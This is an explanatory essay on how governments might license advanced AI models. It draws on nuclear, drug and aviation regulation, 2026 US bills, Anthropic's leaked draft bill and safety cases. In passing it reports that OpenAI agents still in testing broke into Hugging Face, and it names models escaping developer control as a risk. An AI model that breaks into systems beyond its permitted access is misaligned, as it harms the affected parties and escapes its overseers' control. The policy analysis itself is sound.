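Governments have had more trouble with harms that nobody knew were possible. The gases in refrigerators and spray cans were already in use around the world when chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments have also struggled when the harm depends on how millions of people use a product, or when one name covers many different activities. Parson put AI and synthetic biology in this last group. A law that targets "AI" as a whole is likely to cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones.

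AI has since become a mixed case. Its uses are still open-ended, but because it has few leading developers, regulators have control closer to what they have over nuclear power, at least until a company publishes a model's weights.

For the hard cases, Parson suggests that governments take informed speculation about future harms more seriously and be willing to restrict a technology early, sometimes at the research stage. Because some early restrictions will be wrong, officials must be able to tighten or loosen them as they learn more. Legislatures would also have to let expert agencies decide more of what the rules cover.

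Parson acknowledges that some of the controls will turn out to have been unnecessary, and that power would move from elected politicians to experts, who are harder for voters to hold to account. He considers this approach a middle course between regulation that doesn't work and calls for outright bans.

### Asilomar and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes acted before any harm occurred. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

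About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few were to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. As experience suggested that the risks were lower than feared, the NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years. American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982, so the early caution did not delay the technology for long.

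Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop before an accident, but it doesn't show that stopping prevented one. Parson notes that if nobody could estimate the danger, the later safety record might reflect luck more than good judgement. Asilomar also had little influence on people who wanted to do harm. The participants left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was secretly building a huge weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

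Scientists gave an even earlier warning about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants.

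In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought that nobody would be able to make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade. They recommended that scientists not try to make one and that funders not pay for such attempts, but they supported work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells, and one of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up her project. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop.

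The appeal had no legal force, and it is too early to know whether everyone will respect it. But it avoids much of Collingridge's dilemma, because biologists understand enough to describe the danger while no industry yet depends on mirror bacteria. Advanced AI is a harder case because people disagree more about the danger and companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

### The case for waiting

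Some critics of early regulation think the lag is useful. Lawmakers who act early know little about the technology, and their mistakes can be hard to undo because companies spend money on complying, consultants sell advice, and established firms may come to like rules that keep out smaller rivals. Regulation has its own version of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time people understand what is wrong with a rule, too many of them benefit from keeping it.

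The AI Act gives this view some support. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no chapter on the models that now cause the most concern. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), argues that the law regulates too much and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic. If this is right, the EU postponed flawed rules because that was easier than correcting them.

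The recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, were early and strict, but the National Institutes of Health could revise them without a new law from Congress. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting could resolve the dilemma. His advice favours rules that an agency can amend or that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and it counts against releasing a technology that nobody can recall.

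Waiting is useful only if people learn enough before the serious harm occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early rule costs $10 billion a year in lost benefits and might prevent a $10 trillion loss. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. If officials discover after two years that the danger was imaginary and repeal the rule, the waste will be $20 billion. Companies that benefit from the rule could raise that to $200 billion by keeping it in force for twenty years.

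## How a permission system works, and what is proposed for AI

How much harm a mistaken rule does, and how quickly officials can correct it, depends on how lawmakers design the rule. The American permission systems for reactors, drugs and aircraft share nine parts: a trigger, an application, evidence, a review, a decision, conditions, monitoring, withdrawal and appeal. The AI proposals in Congress differ mainly in which of these parts they include and how strict they make them.

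### From trigger to appeal

The trigger determines who must apply for permission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone in the United States to run a reactor without a licence, and anyone running one is likely to know it. For drugs, the trigger depends partly on the seller's claims. A company needs approval to sell a plant extract as a treatment for a disease, but usually not to sell the same extract as a dietary supplement. A badly drawn trigger therefore encourages companies to change a product's label without changing the product.

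In the application, the company describes what it wants to do. Regulators often split the application into stages so that they can ask for more proof as more people are exposed to the technology. A drug company applies once to test a drug on people and again to sell it. A reactor traditionally needs one permit for building and another for operating, although companies can now apply for both together. An aircraft maker can get an experimental certificate for test flights long before its design is ready for passengers.

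The kind of evidence an applicant provides depends on what it can safely test. Drug companies run controlled trials. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a large airliner, the manufacturer must show that everyone aboard can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Melting down a full-size reactor as a test would be too dangerous, so an applicant for a reactor license calculates how the plant would behave if a pipe burst or the power failed. AI developers would probably have to make a similar argument, known as a safety case.

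Officials then review the evidence and may ask for more, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The NRC also gets advice from a committee of independent experts, while the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The decision is often "not yet" rather than a final no. When the FDA turns down a drug, for example, it sends the company a letter listing what is missing, and the company can try again.

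Conditions let a regulator approve something it would otherwise refuse. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors could prescribe it, and women who might become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. Monitoring shows whether companies keep to the conditions. Drug companies have to report serious side effects, and the NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants.

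Withdrawal ends or suspends the permission. In June 1979 the FAA suspended its approval of the DC-10's design after an engine tore off one of the airliners in Chicago and the crash killed 273 people. American DC-10s stayed on the ground for about five weeks. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

Finally, a company can appeal the agency's decision in court. Judges usually ask whether the agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds, and leave the technical judgement to the agency. Opponents can sometimes bring a challenge too, for example by asking for a hearing before the NRC licenses a nearby reactor.

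### The burden of proof

Evidence about a new technology is often inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a product is seriously dangerous. If the company has to show that the product is at least 95% likely to be safe, officials will refuse it. If officials have to show that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, it goes on sale. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for every estimate of danger between 5% and 50%. Real laws use words instead of percentages, but the effect is similar. American law puts the burden on the applicant for drugs, reactors and airliners, and on the government for most consumer goods.

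The burden of proof tends to shift to the regulator once a product is on sale. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on provisional evidence. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found that the drug did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and the approval ended only in 2023. Patients could at least stop taking Makena, whereas a regulator that changes its mind about an AI model cannot get the weights back once the developer has published them.

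### When the regulator stays silent

A permission system also needs a rule for what happens if the regulator does not answer. The American drug law of 1938 treated silence as approval, and Congress reversed that in 1962. A company may now start testing a drug on people thirty days after applying unless the FDA objects, but may not sell it without explicit approval. Congress made a similar change for new industrial chemicals in 2016. Manufacturers could previously go ahead if the Environmental Protection Agency took no action within ninety days, but now they must wait for the agency's decision.

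When a permission system treats a regulator's silence as approval, a slow or understaffed regulator doesn't hold companies back, but it may leave the public at risk. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in a proposed federal framework for AI. Developers would have to submit new models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. But CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

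In a hypothetical example, developers submit 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and the agency can finish only 12 reviews on time. It detects 80% of the dangerous models it reviews and can block them. If models are approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, about one dangerous model a year gets through (2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 1.04). If models must instead wait for a review, the number falls to 0.24, but eight models are left waiting, about seven of them harmless. With enough staff to review all 20 on time, the agency would let through 0.4 dangerous models a year under either rule, and no models would be left waiting. More staff would therefore remove most of the conflict between safety and delay.

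### Milder and stronger forms

The mildest rule is notification, under which a company tells the government what it is doing but does not need an answer. Registration goes further by putting the company on an official list, usually with continuing duties such as reporting accidents. Approval requires the company to wait for the government's permission before going ahead. A moratorium forbids the activity for everyone, however good their evidence, until a date passes or lawmakers lift it.

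Notification is close to approval if officials can object before the activity starts, as under the thirty-day rule for drug trials. It can also help a government prepare stricter rules, because the government can't easily judge which activities need approval without knowing which companies are involved and what accidents they have had.

Politicians have proposed moratoriums and bans for AI too. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 7 December, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). Under a moratorium, officials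 don't have to judge each model, but they still have to define what it covers, and "superintelligence" is much harder to define than a reactor.

### Before training, internal use or release

The best-known early plan for an AI permission system is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that the most capable models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to other developers.

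They proposed that governments and experts write safety standards, that developers register and report to regulators, and that someone enforce the standards. Under the standards, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and watch for new dangers afterwards. The enforcement options they discussed ranged from voluntary certification to a licence for releasing a model, and possibly another for training one. They warned that badly designed rules could slow innovation or favour established companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models that year, and describes how far the political mood has since moved away from safety rules.

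Requiring a licence before training lets a regulator refuse permission before there is a dangerous model to steal or lose control of. But neither the company nor the regulator can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Officials would therefore mostly judge the company's security and its plans for testing, much as the NRC judges a design before construction starts.

A check before internal use would cover some dangers that a check before release would miss. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. AI companies also use new models to write code and do research, sometimes long before customers can use them. But developers produce many versions of a model during training, so a regulator would have to specify which changes need a new approval, or else approve versions almost continuously.

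Before release, officials can test a nearly finished product, as drug regulators do. Release is also the last point at which they can stop a model whose developer plans to publish the weights. A sensible system might use all three points but require little before training and much more before release. Staging the requirements this way would also allow the small trials that Wildavsky defended.

### Computing power, ability or company

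The position of the check limits the choice of trigger. A developer cannot measure a model's abilities before training it, but can predict how much computing power the training will use. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^26 operations.

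Several American bills use that figure. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or hacking. The commerce secretary would have had to recommend changes to this definition at least every two years.

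The threshold needs regular updating because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth of the computing power, well below the threshold. The threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, even though this can make the model considerably more capable.

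A model's measured abilities are closer to what people worry about than its size is. A law could require approval for any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever its size. But such a law would depend on good tests, and it would give developers a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

Dean Ball, who also proposed the safe harbour for certified developers, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a third kind of trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the company itself if it met a threshold, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its secrets and how it uses its models internally. A spending threshold would also spare start-ups and would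 not need adjusting whenever training methods change.

A company trigger works well for duties that apply to the whole business, such as security and incident reporting. But it misses a small company that modifies someone else's published model, or a new laboratory that makes a breakthrough on a small budget. California's law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and it imposes extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. For a check before release, it is probably best to use computing power or company size to decide who must submit to testing, and the model's measured ability to decide how strict the conditions should be.

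### Three bills in Congress

The three main American bills developed quickly during 2026. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), compares this draft with state laws. The two representatives then narrowed it to the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that they introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees.

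On 19 November Trahan summarised a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

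| Part | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | One Democratic senator | Two Democratic representatives and one Republican | One Democratic representative |
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Deployment of a frontier model |
| Evidence and review | Independent organisations evaluate the model | Government evaluators inside the company test the model | Independent organisations evaluate the model |
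| Decision | The regulator has to approve the release | The model has to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| If the regulator stays silent | The release waits | A model that has met the standards can go ahead | The release can go ahead |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | The regulator can limit growth in abilities or in resources, and require human oversight | None |

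The row on silence follows from the basic design of each bill, and detailed deadlines could change it. For instance, if the MONITOR Act gave the regulator sixty days and then treated silence as approval, it would work much like the drug law of 1938.

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that creates a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach to releases into law. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media. He also liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill leaves evaluation to independent organisations, so how well it works depends heavily on who licenses and pays them, and on whether the regulator can check their work.

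The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* gives some reasons for relying on the federal government, although not in support of this bill: the government has classified intelligence, experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and secure computers, a combination no private company can match. But hiring many specialists at AI industry salaries would cost much more than the $10 million or less that Congress gave CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

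Under the SAFE draft, the regulator could require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight and to keep within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the resources they put into development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Such a power has no close parallel in the industries described above. The FDA, for example, can refuse to approve a drug, but it does not tell drug companies how fast to do research. The argument for the power is that self-improving AI could change faster than anyone could test it.

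In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs, Maloy defends the bill by arguing that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, which puts the burden of proof on developers. The bill's sponsors also promise due process for companies, civil penalties for violations, and emergency powers for serious and immediate danger. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which seems to describe the break-in at Hugging Face.

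The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons would grow about 32-fold in that time. But a regulator could not responsibly enforce standards it had not yet written, and the EU's trouble with its technical standards suggests that even 18 months might be too short. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring simple things first, such as access for government testers, and adding the full standards later.

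The FRONTIER Act has always relied more on disclosure. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, explains the July version. Developers would publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, covering its abilities, intended uses and risks, and would report serious incidents to the government. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the Act "a visibility bill at heart", although one with strong enforcement powers, including an emergency power.

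Without binding government standards, an evaluator has little to compare a model with except the company's own promises. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations wrote to the Senate demanding, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act would meet the last two demands but would not set binding standards. It would still give the government much more information than it has now, and a later law could base standards on that information.

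### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

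The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before it could act. The draft would bar every other department and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

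Anthropic confirmed the draft. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said it contained proposals the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June, and called them "sensible policies". The draft would add outside evaluation and incident reports at the federal level. Requiring a judge's agreement would also protect developers from officials who wanted to stop a model for political reasons. In June, sudden export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for more than two weeks.

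In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. He also fears that passing it would discourage Congress from adopting a stronger law. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told reporters that without licensing, they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

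At least for catastrophic risk, the main problem with the thresholds is that Anthropic's draft makes them a test the government must meet before it can act. California uses the same figures to define the risks that developers have to plan for and report. The size of the thresholds matters less, because a disaster of the kind this argument is about would do far more than $1 billion in damage.

The word "imminent" weakens the draft more. If officials thought a model had a 5% chance of helping someone start a pandemic within two years, the risk would be enormous, but a judge could reasonably decide that it was not imminent. American drug law similarly lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard". A secretary has used that power only once, in 1977, against a diabetes drug called phenformin. The drug system can manage with such a narrow emergency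 power because the FDA examines every new drug before approving it. In Anthropic's draft, the emergency power would be the government's only way to stop a model.

Anthropic admitted that the wording of the part of the draft that overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting was "not precise enough", and promised to rewrite it. The rewrite would answer one objection, but the government would still bear the burden of proof.

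### Laws that require disclosure

No American state yet requires approval before a developer releases a general-purpose AI model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives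 developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version of the act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators removed that provision from the final law.

These laws make it harder for a company to hide a danger or quietly abandon a promise. But a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing it and following it. SB 53 gives California officials no power to stop the release of a new model, even if they read an alarming report about it.

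Massachusetts may go further and require developers of the most capable models to have outside evaluators check those models for catastrophic dangers, as Mendelsohn (2026) describes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The state Senate has approved this requirement as part of an economic development bill, but the House version does not include it. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on the bill since 30 July, and it will lapse if they do not agree by 5 January.

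The European Union's rules for general-purpose models are stricter than the American state laws, but a developer that has met its duties under them still does not have to wait for permission. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise, and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer also has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

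### The chances of passage

The most important negotiations in 2026 were in the Senate, between the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block certain unsafe models, and that companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, which would put some of the burden of proof on developers, but only when the secretary asked.

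*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Cruz said the parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). One dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

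The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. None of the three House and Senate bills has had a committee vote in its present form, and little time is left, so there is almost no chance that one will become law before then. Their sponsors are preparing for the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published report to a licence, so the poll is weak evidence of support for permission systems in particular. Some Republicans have backed strict rules. In 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to require government testing of AI before release, according to Biometric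 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

State laws are a harder problem. Many supporters of a federal law, including Cruz, want it to replace a patchwork of state rules. When the original FRONTIER Act came out, the Democrat Scott Peters praised it for doing this in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte. But many Democrats and some conservatives object to overriding the states. The Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The three current bills avoid that dispute by leaving stronger state laws in place, but then Cruz and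 much of the industry don't get what they most wanted in exchange for federal rules.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will therefore need substantial Republican support, and so far one Republican has sponsored one of the three bills. A compromise that combines disclosure, incident reports and mandatory testing with an emergency power to block models looks achievable in the next two years. A licence for every advanced model is much less likely unless the president supports it or another accident does more harm than the break-in at Hugging Face.

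## What a regulator can know before it says yes

The bills in Congress assume that someone can tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one before its release. Regulators can usually do this with medicines, because the most common harms show up in trials on a few thousand people. This is much harder when the harm is rare or new, and harder still when the applicant knows about the harm and doesn't disclose it.

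### Counting failures

If a new drug damages the liver of one patient in a hundred, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will produce about thirty cases. Doctors will recognise them because they have studied liver damage from drugs for decades.

If the drug instead kills one patient in 10,000, the same trial has a 74% chance of recording no deaths from it at all (0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.74). A clean result limits the risk, but does not show that it is zero. To find the limit, let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose that n independent trials all go well, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the largest failure rate that fits this result is the one that makes the probability 5%:

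(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By statisticians' rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials without a failure. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million such trials.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No surgeon had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The results were still consistent with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

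The rule uses the count of trials and no other knowledge. If ten people drink a new brand of mineral water and survive, the exact formula allows a death rate as high as 26%, which nobody would believe. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining the count with existing knowledge, because a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions. But there is often little existing knowledge about a new technology.

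AI developers can run three million automated tests on a model fairly cheaply, so they can collect much larger samples than drug companies can. But if a model answered a billion questions a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 failures a day. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and developers learn little from three million ordinary questions about what a determined attacker could get from the model. The worst harms, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, can't safely be tested by letting someone try.

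### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts how likely a severe reactor accident was. They estimated a chance of around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

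Probabilistic risk assessment replaces such guesses with a calculation. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail for each one to become serious, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses its cooling this way once in ten million years. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that something such as a flood disables both pumps together, the accident becomes about eleven times as likely. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded almost all the backup generators at once.

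The first full assessment was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about sixty people three years. It estimated the chance per reactor per year at 1 in 20,000 for a core melt and about 1 in a billion for the worst accident it considered, with 3,300 early deaths. American reactors of the type it covered had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only melt rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. Only the study's calculations supported its estimate, which was 300 times lower.

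A panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticised the study for understating its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism and disavowed the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, explains in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident restored the method's credibility, because the study had identified small coolant leaks and operators' mistakes as important possible causes of a meltdown.

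Later experience is only weak evidence against the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1975, with one core melt. At the estimated rate, 4,000 reactor-years would produce about 0.2 melts on average, with an 18% chance of at least one.

The worldwide record looks worse. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, counted three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima's three reactors count as one accident or three. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the high end of what plant assessments usually give, they would have expected about one. If one is the right expectation, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time. Sornette and his colleagues warn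 against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. The count also includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the 1975 study did not cover.

The stronger evidence comes from 99 nuclear accidents of all sizes, among which those costing more than $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as the older assessments had predicted. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) used a larger set of 174 accidents and found that costly ones had become rarer since the 1970s. But Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946, so the total in 2010 was less than half of what it was a year later.

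Probabilistic risk assessment is therefore more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for proving that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. A regulator can be more confident that a second pump makes a plant safer than that the final risk estimate is accurate.

### Safety cases

Engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, but they have no comparable figures for the parts of an AI model. A developer can instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have used such arguments for railways, submarines and air traffic control.

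A safety case begins with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. Suppose that a company wants to offer a new model to the public through its own servers. It claims that this will not noticeably raise the chance of a novice making a biological weapon. An outline might look like this:

1. The company knows how much the model could help. Testers turned off its refusals and compared novices who used it with novices who had only the internet.
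2. Safeguards block dangerous help. Outside specialists spent weeks trying to get round them.
3. Staff would notice anyone who succeeded and close the account in time. The company ran unannounced drills.
4. Thieves could not take the model and run it without safeguards. Independent experts attacked the company's security.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. The outline also shows when the argument fails. If the company published the weights, for example, its safeguards, monitoring and security would no longer protect anyone.

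But a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If ten independent claims all have to be true and a reviewer is 99% sure of each, she should be only about 90% sure of the conclusion. A 10% chance of being wrong is far too high when the harm could be catastrophic. Like a risk assessment, a safety case can also leave out a danger nobody thought of.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour requiring developers to present a safety case before development begins, but they worry that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

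### An FDA for AI?

Several people have proposed regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether this could work. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, and argue that each makes the other more effective. Companies test carefully because they need approval, and the results give officials a basis for a reasoned decision. Drug companies also want to keep the regulator's trust because they repeatedly return with new products.

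AI fits this system badly. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, but other companies and users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and the original tests may then no longer apply. An unreleased model is also a target for theft, whereas a failed drug can be stored harmlessly.

It is also unclear what officials should measure. Drug reviewers know most of the ways a medicine can hurt people and can estimate how often each happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list all of AI's serious harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Testers tend to look for harms they can already imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, officials' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

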